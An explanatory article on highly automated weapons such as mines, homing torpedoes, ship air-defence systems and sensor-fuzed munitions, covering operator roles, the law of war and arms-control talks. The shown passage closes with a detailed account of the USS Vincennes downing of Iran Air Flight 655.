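# Highly automated weapons and the limited role of their human operators: the disputed historical cases

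## What does the human operator of a highly automated weapon do?

A highly automated weapon carries out some or all of the steps of an attack by itself. It finds an object with its sensors, checks whether the object matches a stored description, and in some cases fires without an order. Examples include sea mines, homing torpedoes, the guns warships use against incoming missiles, and drones that seek out radars. People still set the limits of these weapons, switch them on and often watch them work. Even so, several have struck the wrong target or been used in attacks where governments and investigators dispute whether anyone chose the target.

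Much of the argument concerns autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Observers disagree on whether such weapons exist. The American defence analysts Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, started from the premise that they "generally do not exist today". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, still describes the lethal kind as "not yet in widespread development". Its account of American holdings has become more guarded. An earlier edition, which USNI News reproduced, stated that the United States had none in its inventory. The 2025 edition said only that the country was "not known to" have them, and the 2026 edition notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed any.

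The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, takes the opposite view. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), it called the use of such weapons in armed conflict "already a reality" and listed examples, including mines, ships' close-in guns and some loitering munitions (explosive drones that circle until they or their operators find a target). In August 2026, it described them in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) as "here – and spreading fast". That month, Al-Monitor (2026) cited experts as saying that nobody had yet confirmed the use of a fully autonomous weapon directly against people.

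These statements conflict less than they seem to. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire on their own under supervision, but treated them as exceptions, while the ICRC treats much the same weapons as the norm. They disagree mostly about wording, such as whether a mine belongs in the class, and very little about what the machines can do. It is therefore more useful to begin with a single attack and ask who does what.

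### One engagement, step by step

Air defence shows the division of labour between operator and machine most clearly. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) traced the first automatic air-defence system to the Second World War and found that the operating principle had not changed since. They counted at least 89 countries with such systems. Suppose one of these systems protects a warship and something is flying towards it.

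The radar detects the object when a radio pulse bounces back from it. Successive echoes give its track, which consists of its position, course and speed. The machine does all of this alone, faster than any human could.

Identification is harder. The computer compares the track with a stored description called a target profile. Phalanx, an American 20 mm gun that is a ship's last defence against missiles, applies three tests: whether the object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its path, and how fast it is moving. Phalanx ignores anything outside a preset speed range, which the crew can adjust by hand. None of the tests establishes what the object is, so a friendly aircraft on a collision course with the ship, at a speed within that range, could pass all three.

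Missile systems therefore often add identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which the defender sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft returns the right answer. As Boulanin and Verbruggen point out, IFF can only confirm friends. An aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or an ally whose equipment has failed. Close-in guns seldom carry IFF. Crews also feed in the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which the computer uses to mark out zones in which it may fire. If there is time, an operator can intervene at this stage by checking the track against other information, such as a radio call or an airline timetable.

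The next step, target selection, determines which object the weapon will attack. When several tracks qualify, the computer ranks them by fixed rules. A close-in gun attacks the most imminent threat first. Iron Dome, the Israeli system that intercepts rockets, estimates where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. A person can reorder the list or remove a track from it if the system is set to wait for them.

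The next step is the engagement, the use of force against the selected target. The launcher either holds fire until an operator approves or fires unless an operator stops it. Afterwards the radar shows whether the track has vanished or is still closing, and the crew or the computer shoots again, turns to the next target or ceases fire.

Much of the human contribution comes before any of this. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of an expert meeting in Switzerland, includes an exchange about C-RAM, a land-based relative of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases. One speaker maintained that the commander keeps the decision to attack, because the commander chooses when to activate the gun, oversees it and can switch it off. Others asked whether its speed left time to intervene. The speaker replied that the gun ran only for limited periods.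 That does limit how often a mistake could happen, but the reply did not address whether anyone could stop a particular burst.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe the operator's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that ends in an attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and no person can intervene in time.

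Scharre and Horowitz sorted existing weapons this way. They classed homing torpedoes and most guided missiles as having a human in the loop, even those that can't be recalled after launch, because the person firing has already chosen a particular ship or aircraft. Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for warships, and Patriot, a land-based missile system, can operate with a human on the loop. Their out-of-the-loop category contains the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area for radars, and sea mines that release a torpedo when a vessel passes. In both cases, whoever launches or lays the weapon knows what kind of target it will attack but not which one.

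The middle position, on the loop, covers the widest range of real situations and can include operators who are effectively out of the loop for the first shot. The ICRC reported in 2025 that human operators supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. Scharre and Horowitz consider such supervision an important safeguard, but concede that the operator may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement and able only to prevent the next one.

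On the console these positions appear as modes, whose names vary by system. In a manual mode the operator identifies the target, selects it and fires, using information from the radar and computer. In a semi-automatic mode the computer detects, tracks, ranks and recommends targets, but a person must authorise each launch. In automatic mode the weapon fires at whatever meets its preset criteria unless an operator stops it.

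Many systems offer more than one of these modes. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic setting for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and Patriot and Iron Dome crews choose a mode according to the threat. Armed forces publish little about their rules, so the two researchers can only assume that close-in guns normally run automatically. Because the same weapon can switch within minutes from having a human in the loop to having one on the loop, an investigator reconstructing an incident has to know which mode the weapon was in at the time, as well as its model.

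### How much time there is

Militaries justify automatic mode by the short time available to respond. A sea-skimming missile flies so low that the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship's radar until it is close. If the radar first detects the missile at 20 km and it flies at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, it will reach the ship in about 67 seconds (20,000 ÷ 300).

The operator has only part of those 67 seconds. Suppose the crew wants to destroy the missile at least 5 km from the ship. The missile covers the 15 km to that point in 50 seconds. An interceptor averaging 600 m/s needs about 8 seconds to meet it there, so it must leave the ship by the 42nd second. If the radar and computer take 10 seconds to form a reliable track and put it on a screen, that leaves about 32 seconds to notice the track, rule out a friendly or civilian aircraft, consult a superior and give the order.

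The interceptor's speed, the 5 km line and the 10 seconds are illustrative figures, but the result is sensitive to small changes in any of them. If the radar first sees the missile at 10 km instead of 20, the missile reaches the 5 km line in under 17 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take 18 seconds, which leaves no time for a decision. A missile three times as fast, first seen at 20 km, also leaves no time for a decision. A machine can work within such limits. Rapier, a British air-defence missile, goes from detection to launch in 6 seconds, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen. If the interceptors miss, a gun with a range of 2 km can fire for less than 7 seconds before impact.

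The calculation supports automatic fire against missiles of this kind, but not against everything that could be mistaken for one on radar. A slower or more distant aircraft leaves the operator minutes to check, so lack of time alone does not explain a failure to do so.

### What the operator decides in advance

When nobody approves individual shots, the key human decision is to activate the weapon, by switching it on or launching it. The ICRC argues that each attack legally begins at that moment, and that the user must therefore foresee every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area it covers and for as long as it stays active. It acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

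That foresight depends on the target profile. Target recognition software dates from the 1970s. In the weapons that Boulanin and Verbruggen surveyed, it matched sensor data to a template, such as the shape and height of a tank or the sound of a submarine. They found that the software made more errors in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds. Automatic sentry guns could recognise a human being but not tell a soldier from a civilian. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Even when working as intended, it may just as easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

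Keeping a person at the controls does not remove the problem, because operators are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Under stress, they can also disbelieve a display that is correct.

Some governments and engineers distinguish "automated" weapons, which follow fixed rules and so behave predictably, from "autonomous" ones, which choose among courses of action in ways that nobody can fully predict. By that definition, almost everything described so far is automated. The distinction has some value for engineers, who must test the software, but it is hard to apply. All three speakers on the subject at the 2016 ICRC meeting agreed that no clear line separates the two. A machine's sophistication also does not determine what its operator does. A landmine follows one rule (if the weight on it lies between two values, explode) and leaves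 the human out of the loop, while an advanced missile may attack only what a pilot has chosen. The ICRC observes that weapons can be autonomous without artificial intelligence, as some air-defence systems are, since these generally run on simple, rule-based software.

### The law and the public debate

Three rules of the law of war recur in the disputes. Distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, and it protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions are the steps an attacker must take before and during an attack, such as verifying the target, choosing means that spare civilians and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected. All three rules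 bind people rather than machines, and they require judgements about circumstances that can change between the weapon's activation and impact.

The public debate is much younger than the weapons. In November 2012 the advocacy group Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a case against "killer robots", and in the same month the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, took the matter to the Human Rights Council in 2013. States began talks in May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2017 they handed the talks to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

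The talks work by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on 21 November 2026. The experts will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding.

The weapons and incidents that feed the argument go back to the Second World War.

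| Date | Weapon | Place | Disputed human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | Wren homing torpedo | Atlantic | Whether the submarine's crew or the torpedo selected the ship |
| About 1980 | Captor torpedo mine | US Navy minefields | Whether laying a mine amounts to choosing its target |
| 1988 | Aegis combat system | Persian Gulf | How far the crew relied on the system in identifying an airliner |
| 1990s onwards | Harpy loitering munition | Israel and export customers | Whether choosing an area and a type of radar is choosing a target |
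| 1991 | Phalanx gun | Persian Gulf | Whether the crew should have left the gun in automatic mode |
| 2003 | Patriot missile system | Iraq and Kuwait | Whether crews could judge the computer's identification before firing |
| 2005 onwards | Brimstone missile | British aircraft | Whether the crew picks vehicles or only the area to search |
| 2007 | Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun | Lohatla, South Africa | Whether anyone could have stopped the gun once it began firing |
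| 2010 | SGR-A1 sentry gun | Korean border | Whether the gun needs a person's permission to fire |
| 2020 | Kargu-2 drone | Libya | Whether an operator chose the people under attack |
| 2022 onwards | Drones with automatic targeting | Ukraine | Whether the drone picks a target or completes a pilot's attack |
| 2023 onwards | Target-recommendation software | Gaza | Whether officers checked what they approved |

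## Did mines and homing weapons already act without an operator?

Mines are older than any homing weapon, and they have always detonated without an operator. A soldier or sailor places and arms the mine, and then whatever comes along sets it off.

The classic sea mine is a contact mine, a buoyant metal case on a cable that holds it just below the surface. Soft lead horns stick out of the case, each containing a glass tube of acid. When a ship's hull bends a horn, the tube breaks, the acid runs into a battery, and the current fires the detonator. According to the online law journal Just Security, an Iranian mine broke the keel of the American warship Samuel B. Roberts in 1988 and nearly sank it. Iran still has contact mines. *Guide To Iran's Naval Mines* (Sutton, 2026) lists the Maham-1, most versions of which carry 120 kg of explosive.

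An influence mine detects ships without contact, by sensing the changes they make in their surroundings. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field, propellers make noise, and a moving hull lowers the water pressure beneath it. Iran's Maham-2, which lies on the sea floor with a 320 kg charge, can use magnetic or acoustic sensors. According to Sutton, it can also stay inactive for several days after laying, and it has a counter that lets a set number of ships pass before it explodes. If the crew sets the counter to five, the mine will attack the sixth ship, regardless of what kind of ship it is. The delay and the counter make the mine much harder to sweep, since a channel that several ships have crossed safely may still contain live mines.

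On land, an anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, handles it or disturbs a tripwire. The ICRC's *Banning Anti-Personnel Mines* (1998) gives the pressure needed to set one off as 0.5 to 50 kg, compared with 100 to 300 kg for a typical anti-vehicle mine. The higher threshold protects most pedestrians, but a bus will set off an anti-vehicle mine as easily as a tank will.

The person who lays a mine always chooses the place, the trigger and sometimes how long the mine stays active. The mine may explode years later, and an ordinary mine has no link through which anyone could check the target or call off the attack. It also doesn't report back, which makes false claims easier. In November 2026 Iran's Revolutionary Guards were announcing daily that ships had hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet of the Persian Gulf. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear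 to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that naval experts doubted these claims.

### The Hague rules of 1907

Both navies laid contact mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, and many broke loose and drifted into shipping lanes. They sank neutral merchant ships and fishing boats, some after the war had ended. The governments that met at The Hague in 1907 wanted to protect neutral shipping, but they only restricted the use of these mines, conceding in the preamble to Hague Convention VIII that it was "impossible to forbid the employment of automatic submarine contact mines".

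Under the US State Department's published text, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must do so once it has missed its target. States must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping, announce danger zones when military needs allow, and do their utmost to remove their mines after the war.

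The one-hour rule in Hague Convention VIII limits how long a drifting mine may stay dangerous with nobody controlling it. The convention does not require mines to distinguish warships from liners. Its ban on mining enemy ports applies only when the "sole object" is to intercept commercial shipping, so a navy can avoid the ban by claiming a military purpose as well. The convention also binds its parties only in wars where every belligerent has joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article from the US Naval War College, finds that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and that its wording leaves out modern influence mines. The article still concludes that the convention shaped customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states.

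Lawyers turned to the convention again in 2026, arguing in another Just Security analysis that Iran had mined the Strait of Hormuz without taking precautions for peaceful shipping, warning mariners or making the mines harmless afterwards.

### The ban on anti-personnel mines

States eventually agreed on a much stricter rule for landmines. From 1990 the ICRC and other organisations documented large numbers of civilian casualties, many of them after the fighting had stopped. Governments tried to tighten the law in 1995 and 1996 through the CCW, which now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons, but many of them considered the resulting restrictions too weak. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the CCW, and 121 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997.

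UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* (the UN Mine Action Service's copy of the treaty) defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", so whether a mine is banned depends on how it is triggered. A Claymore, for example, is a small mine that sprays steel balls in one direction. The treaty permits it when a soldier watches the approach and sets it off by wire, but bans it when it is attached to a tripwire, even though the explosive and the wounds are the same.

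The negotiators did not apply that principle to every mine. The ban leaves out mines that only a vehicle can set off, although nobody chooses their victims either. The ICRC treats these mines as a lesser threat because armies use fewer of them and people can find them more easily. The ban does cover "smart" anti-personnel mines, which destroy or disarm themselves after a set time, even though the Hague delegates chose a time limit as the remedy for drifting mines.

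Military experts working for the ICRC examined 26 conflicts since the start of the Second World War and found that armies had only rarely followed the legal and military rules for using mines. Defenders of mines used to argue that disciplined armies could fence, map and clear their minefields. According to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), campaigners recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025 by mines and by shells and bombs that had failed to explode when first used. Of these people, 84% were civilians.

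Five states near Russia have nevertheless left the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes six months, so the Baltic exits took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The Polish government argued in its official notice (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025) that hostile neighbours could exploit the imbalance created by its restraint. Earlier in June, before any of the five gave notice, Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the Landmine Ban Treaty Puts Civilians at Risk* (2025) warned that the mines might harm these countries' own citizens more than they harmed any enemy.

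Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. The other members rejected this because the treaty has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. The United States never joined. Abramson reports that in December 2025 its defence secretary lifted the geographic limits on American use of landmines. ABC News reports that 162 countries are still bound by the treaty.

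### Torpedoes that steer by sound

In 1943 Germany and the United States each introduced a torpedo that could follow a moving target. German submarines used the T5, or Wren, mainly against the warships escorting Atlantic convoys. According to Scharre and Horowitz, the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two hydrophones (underwater microphones) that picked up propeller noise. When the sound was stronger on one side, the torpedo turned toward that side.

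The American Mark 24 was a homing torpedo, though the Americans called it a mine to keep its purpose secret. Aircraft dropped it where a submarine had just dived. It circled until its four hydrophones detected the submarine's propellers, then steered towards them. Its first successes came in May 1943, about four months before the T5's first convoy battle, and it is usually credited with sinking 37 submarines during the war.

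A torpedo that homes on propeller noise can home on the wrong propellers, including those of the submarine that fired it. German torpedoes ran straight before they began homing, which put some distance between them and the boat, and the crew had orders to dive deep and keep quiet after firing. The Mark 24's controls overrode its hydrophones if it came too near the surface, and this depth limit protected ships. It had no similar protection for friendly submarines, so aircrews had to know that none was nearby.

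Some submarines were sunk by their own torpedoes during the Second World War, but the best-documented cases involve torpedoes that could not home. The American submarines Tullibee and Tang sank in March and October 1944 after their torpedoes circled back and hit them, and survivors from both crews described what had happened.

The evidence for the T5 is much weaker. Historians have suspected it in the loss of U-972 and U-377, which disappeared in the Atlantic in the winter of 1943–44. Neither boat left survivors, and an Allied attack or an accident could also explain what happened. Divers who explored the wreck of U-869 off New Jersey in the 1990s at first blamed one of its own homing torpedoes, but later research in American naval records pointed to two US escort ships.

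Scharre and Horowitz, who class homing torpedoes as having a human in the loop, argue that the Wren's hydrophones only corrected the crew's aim and that launching the torpedo into empty ocean would have wasted it. This fairly describes how crews used the weapon, but the torpedo could follow a louder ship near the one the crew meant to hit. Allied escorts exploited this by towing noisemakers that drew it away from their propellers. In a crowded convoy, the crew therefore chose a small group of ships, and the strongest sound could determine which of them the torpedo hit. Scharre and Horowitz allow for such cases by counting the selection of a "specific group" of targets as a human choice.

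Some later torpedoes give the operator more control. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting described the Sea Hake, which trails a cable that lets its operator redirect it. The lighter MU90, however, runs on its own after launch and, like the Mark 24, has a depth limit.

### CAPTOR, a mine that releases a torpedo

The US Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR, in service from about 1980, was a mine that held a homing torpedo in a capsule tethered to the sea floor. Its sensors compared the sounds they picked up with stored acoustic signatures of submarines. When a sound matched, the capsule opened and released the torpedo to find and attack the vessel. The United States has since retired the weapon. In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz listed a similar one, the PMK-2, as in service with Russia and China.

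At the 2016 meeting, a speaker said that a navy could not update the signatures in a mine like the CAPTOR because these systems allowed no communication after laying. States would tell other states where the mines were to reduce the risk of hitting the wrong vessel. Some mines would shut down after a set number of weeks, while others would stay active as long as the battery lasted.

The speaker was confident that the stored signatures would keep civilian ships safe, because ships and submarines sound different. But one participant pointed out that more and more civilian craft are now at sea, including underwater vehicles for science and industry, and another worried about weapons that stay active for long periods beyond anyone's reach. A list of signatures fixed before laying can't include vessels that enter service later. It also can't account for a ceasefire, because a submarine sounds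 the same after one begins.

Scharre and Horowitz exclude ordinary mines from the debate on autonomous weapons but include this type, which they consider closer to a loitering munition than to a traditional mine.

### Sensor-fuzed munitions and the cluster-bomb treaty

A sensor-fuzed munition also searches for its own target, but only for a few seconds. Gunners fire a shell such as the Swedish-French BONUS or the German SMArt 155 towards a place where they believe there are armoured vehicles. The shell opens in the air and releases two submunitions, small bombs with their own sensors. Each spins as it falls, so its sensors sweep the ground in a spiral. If the readings match the profile of an armoured vehicle, the charge explodes and drives a slug of metal through the vehicle's thin roof. If nothing matches, the submunition should self-destruct.

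The gunners choose the area, and the submunition selects a particular vehicle. Scharre and Horowitz, who discuss an American bomb of this kind, still consider the human to be in the loop. The weapon can't wait or search several kilometres of ground, so it is useless unless the person launching it already knows of a specific group of vehicles.

These weapons became a difficulty when governments negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. The treaty bans weapons that scatter explosive submunitions, many of which fail to explode and kill civilians later. Article 2 exempts a munition with submunitions that search for targets only if it meets all of these conditions:

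- It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
- Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
- Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
- Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
- Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, which leaves it inert if self-destruction fails.

BONUS and SMArt 155 qualify, but the American CBU-105 bomb does not. It holds ten canisters, each of which releases four warheads with their own sensors. The canisters alone exceed the limit of nine submunitions. Counting the warheads instead gives 40 submunitions, each below the four-kilogram minimum.

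Supporters of the exemption argued that a better sensor makes a weapon more acceptable. A submunition that explodes only over a vehicle it has detected, and otherwise destroys or disables itself, should neither affect a whole area nor leave live explosives behind. Avoiding those two effects is the treaty's stated reason for the exemption. The ability to find a target without human help was therefore a reason to permit the weapon, whereas anti-personnel mines had been banned because their victims set them off.

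The argument depends on the sensor and the safety devices working in battle, but the third condition concerns only what the designers intended. A "single target object" also need not be a military one, and a sensor that matches heat and shape can't establish who is inside a vehicle. The CBU-105 gives some reason to doubt the safety devices. It has self-destruction and self-deactivation features, yet Human Rights Watch found unexploded warheads from such bombs in Yemen in 2015. The exempt shells are different designs, so this doesn't settle how well they perform.

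### How much do these weapons share with newer ones?

UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists mines among the most common weapons with autonomous functions because, once activated, they "operate autonomously based on trigger mechanisms". There is a good case for including them. People make their decisions before a mine or a radar-hunting drone meets its target, and the weapon then attacks whatever fits its trigger or stored profile.

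Scharre and Horowitz object that mines are simple enough to be predictable, that they stay in place, and that the person who lays them usually knows where they are. Others add that a mine does not classify targets at all. These objections fit a buried anti-personnel mine fairly well, since its pressure plate responds only to weight, but they fit sea mines less well. An acoustic mine crudely sorts sounds, and CAPTOR did so using a stored list. A UN mine expert told UN News (2026) that free-floating sea mines can move with the tides and currents. A simple trigger also makes only the mechanism predictable, since an engineer who knows exactly what pressure will set off a landmine still doesn't know who will step on it.

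Scharre and Horowitz also warn that if every homing weapon counts as autonomous, autonomous weapons have existed since the Second World War and the present debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Their warning is a reason to define "autonomous" narrowly, but it doesn't show that the older weapons worked differently. A later section compares the definitions.

It is more useful to compare weapons by how long they search and over what area. A T5 torpedo searched for minutes and a sensor-fuzed shell searches for seconds, so what the crew knew at launch was probably still true at impact. Users of missiles that search a wide area can be less sure of this. A landmine covers only a few metres, but it can stay active for decades, and mines laid in the Second World War still kill people.

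## Who decided to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655?

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian Airbus over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers gave the order and turned the firing key. The dispute is about why he believed the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending towards his ship, even though the ship's computers had recorded a steady climb.

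Most of the evidence comes from the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), in which Rear Admiral William Fogarty and his team compared the ship's data tapes with its crew's testimony. They did not have the airliner's flight recorders or wreckage, which only Iran could have supplied. A separate inquiry by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO (1989), found that the airliner's crew were properly qualified and showed no sign of being unfit to fly.

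### Aegis and its modes

Aegis links a warship's main radar, computers, display screens and missile launchers. The crew operates it from the combat information centre. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his comments on Fogarty's report that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. Its radar operators could not even tell a large aircraft from a small one. The system gave them an object's position, course, speed and altitude, and they had to work out what it was.

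Descriptions of Aegis usually list four operating modes, from manual to a fully automatic one often called Auto-Special. The crew enters the firing conditions, known as doctrine, beforehand. In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) describes requiring an operator's permission to fire as standard peacetime practice.

The released version of Fogarty's report doesn't name the mode the Vincennes was using, and its section on doctrine is blank. But the steps it records rule out automatic fire. The missile supervisor asked for confirmation of the order to engage, received it and pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Rogers turned his key. This sequence fits the semi-automatic mode, which is the one later accounts usually give. One of the ship's two Phalanx guns was in automatic mode that morning, but with a "hold fire" in place, and the other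 was out of order.

### Seven minutes

The Vincennes was already in a gun battle when the airliner took off. At about 7:00 Iranian time, the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery had seen Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship. The Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch the gunboats, and at 9:45 the crew reported that one group of boats had fired at the helicopter. The cruiser headed for the boats, got permission to attack and opened fire at 10:13.

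Fogarty accepted that the boats were closing in and that the ships had acted in self-defence. Iran disputed the American account and sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. It argued in its pleading that the airliner had been in Iranian airspace, over Iranian waters. Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters too, although its crew had said in radio warnings that morning that it was in international waters. The two governments settled the case in 1996.

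Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Civilian and military aircraft shared the airfield, and Iran had recently moved F-14s there. The Vincennes's radar detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles (87 km) away. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy", and the identification supervisor looked it up in the airline timetable. At 10:19 the ship began to warn it by radio, first on the military distress frequency, which airliners don't normally receive, and a minute later on the civilian one.

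At about 10:20 the supervisor announced that the aircraft had sent a military identification code, and reports of an F-14 spread over the crew's headsets. An operator typed "F-14" beside the track on a large screen. Around the same time one of the ship's two main guns jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other gun pointed at the boats, and the turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles.

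At 10:21, Rogers's air-warfare officer, who sat beside him, told the regional commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less, who had no live data link to check the report, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. One man in the room with Rogers jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

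The airliner passed the 20-mile point at 10:22. Rogers held his fire because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. The crew then pointed a missile-guidance radar at the aircraft. A fighter pilot might have reacted, but airliners do not normally carry equipment to detect such a radar. During the next minute Rogers heard reports that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. He gave the order to fire at 10:24:05, when it was about 10 nautical miles away, and the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet (4,100 metres).

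The Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides had sent five warnings on the military frequency and four on the civilian one. Fogarty thought that the pilots, busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres, were probably not listening to the civilian distress channel. He also found that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. In his timeline, only the last civilian-channel warning, from the Sides, includes the airliner's identification code.

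### The tapes and the testimony

The ship's recordings don't match what the crew reported at the time or remembered later about most of the details that made the aircraft seem hostile.

| | Aegis recordings | Crew reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Mode III, 6760, throughout | Mode II, 1100, seen briefly |
| Altitude at 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
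| Altitude at 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| Direction | Climbing from take-off to impact | Descending in the last minutes |
| Speed near the end | 371 to 385 knots | 445 to 450 knots |

The first row concerns identification friend or foe (IFF). Its types of reply are also called modes. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II, and American intelligence associated code 1100 with Iranian F-14s. The identification supervisor read the code from a separate unit that picks up replies only from a chosen distance. According to Fogarty's report, he selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. The aircraft's symbol moved towards the ship, but the unit stayed set to the airfield's distance because an operator had to change the setting by hand.

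Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far over the sea, so a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the Mode II code. This is the most plausible explanation, but it is unproven because nobody has identified the aircraft. The main Aegis track file never held a Mode II code for the airliner.

The public first heard the crew's version. Crowe initially told reporters that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 mph outside its air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* later contrasted these claims with Fogarty's findings. On the day of the attack, President Reagan said it appeared to be "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988).

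### Scenario fulfilment

The reports of a descent came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer whose own console would have shown the aircraft climbing. To explain this, Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist from the navy. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which someone already convinced of what is happening unconsciously distorts or rejects information that doesn't fit.

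The crew had good reasons to expect an attack. Their commanders had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, and Iranian fighters had flown from Bandar Abbas during a sea battle in April. Once the supervisor had announced an F-14, the crew could interpret almost any later fact as consistent with one. They took the aircraft's radio silence as a refusal to answer, and thought the lack of radar signals fitted a fighter flying with its radar off. The coordinator considered the officer running his team weak and inexperienced, so he called out reports himself whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was reportedly yelling. The air-warfare officer passed these reports on to Rogers without checking them, and later testified that he had "no reason to doubt them".

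This account is persuasive, but it is still an interpretation. The specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and tapes of button presses can't show what a crewman thought he saw. Fogarty also suggested more simply that the coordinator may have called out distances which others took for altitudes, or confused the two figures himself. This is easy to believe because the airliner was 12 nautical miles away at 12,370 feet at the start of the last minute, so "twelve, eleven, ten" could have sounded like a descent in thousands of feet. The two explanations may both be true, since a listener who expected an attack would be more likely to mistake distances for altitudes.

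Three other crew members supported the coordinator, though Crowe doubted that they had all reached their conclusion independently. At least one memory was wrong. The air controller's supervisor recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a distance of 6 miles, but that reading appears on the tapes 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea.

### What the screens showed

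Rogers and his senior officers followed events on four large screens, each about a metre square. The screens showed every track's position, course and speed, with a short typed label, but could not show changes in altitude. An officer had to select a track, read its altitude from a small text display on a console, and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

Rogers had his screen set to show the gunboats and usually left the text display to operators he considered better trained to read it. The recordings don't show what he or the air-warfare officer had selected on their consoles, so nobody can tell from them whether either officer called up the correct altitude.

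The air-warfare officer's screen showed the airliner's route as a single line, although the corridor was 20 nautical miles wide. Flight 655 was just over 3 miles from the centre, well inside the corridor, but Rogers took this as evidence that it was not an airliner because the airliners he had watched before kept to the middle.

Aegis also changed the aircraft's track number from 4474 to 4131 during the approach. At 10:22 one operator called up the old number for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 nautical miles away. Some later analysts suspect that someone asked about 4474 and received correct information about the wrong aircraft. This could have happened even though, as Fogarty found, no two aircraft had the same number at the same time. But his published timeline does not show that any such information reached Rogers.

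### Human error or bad design?

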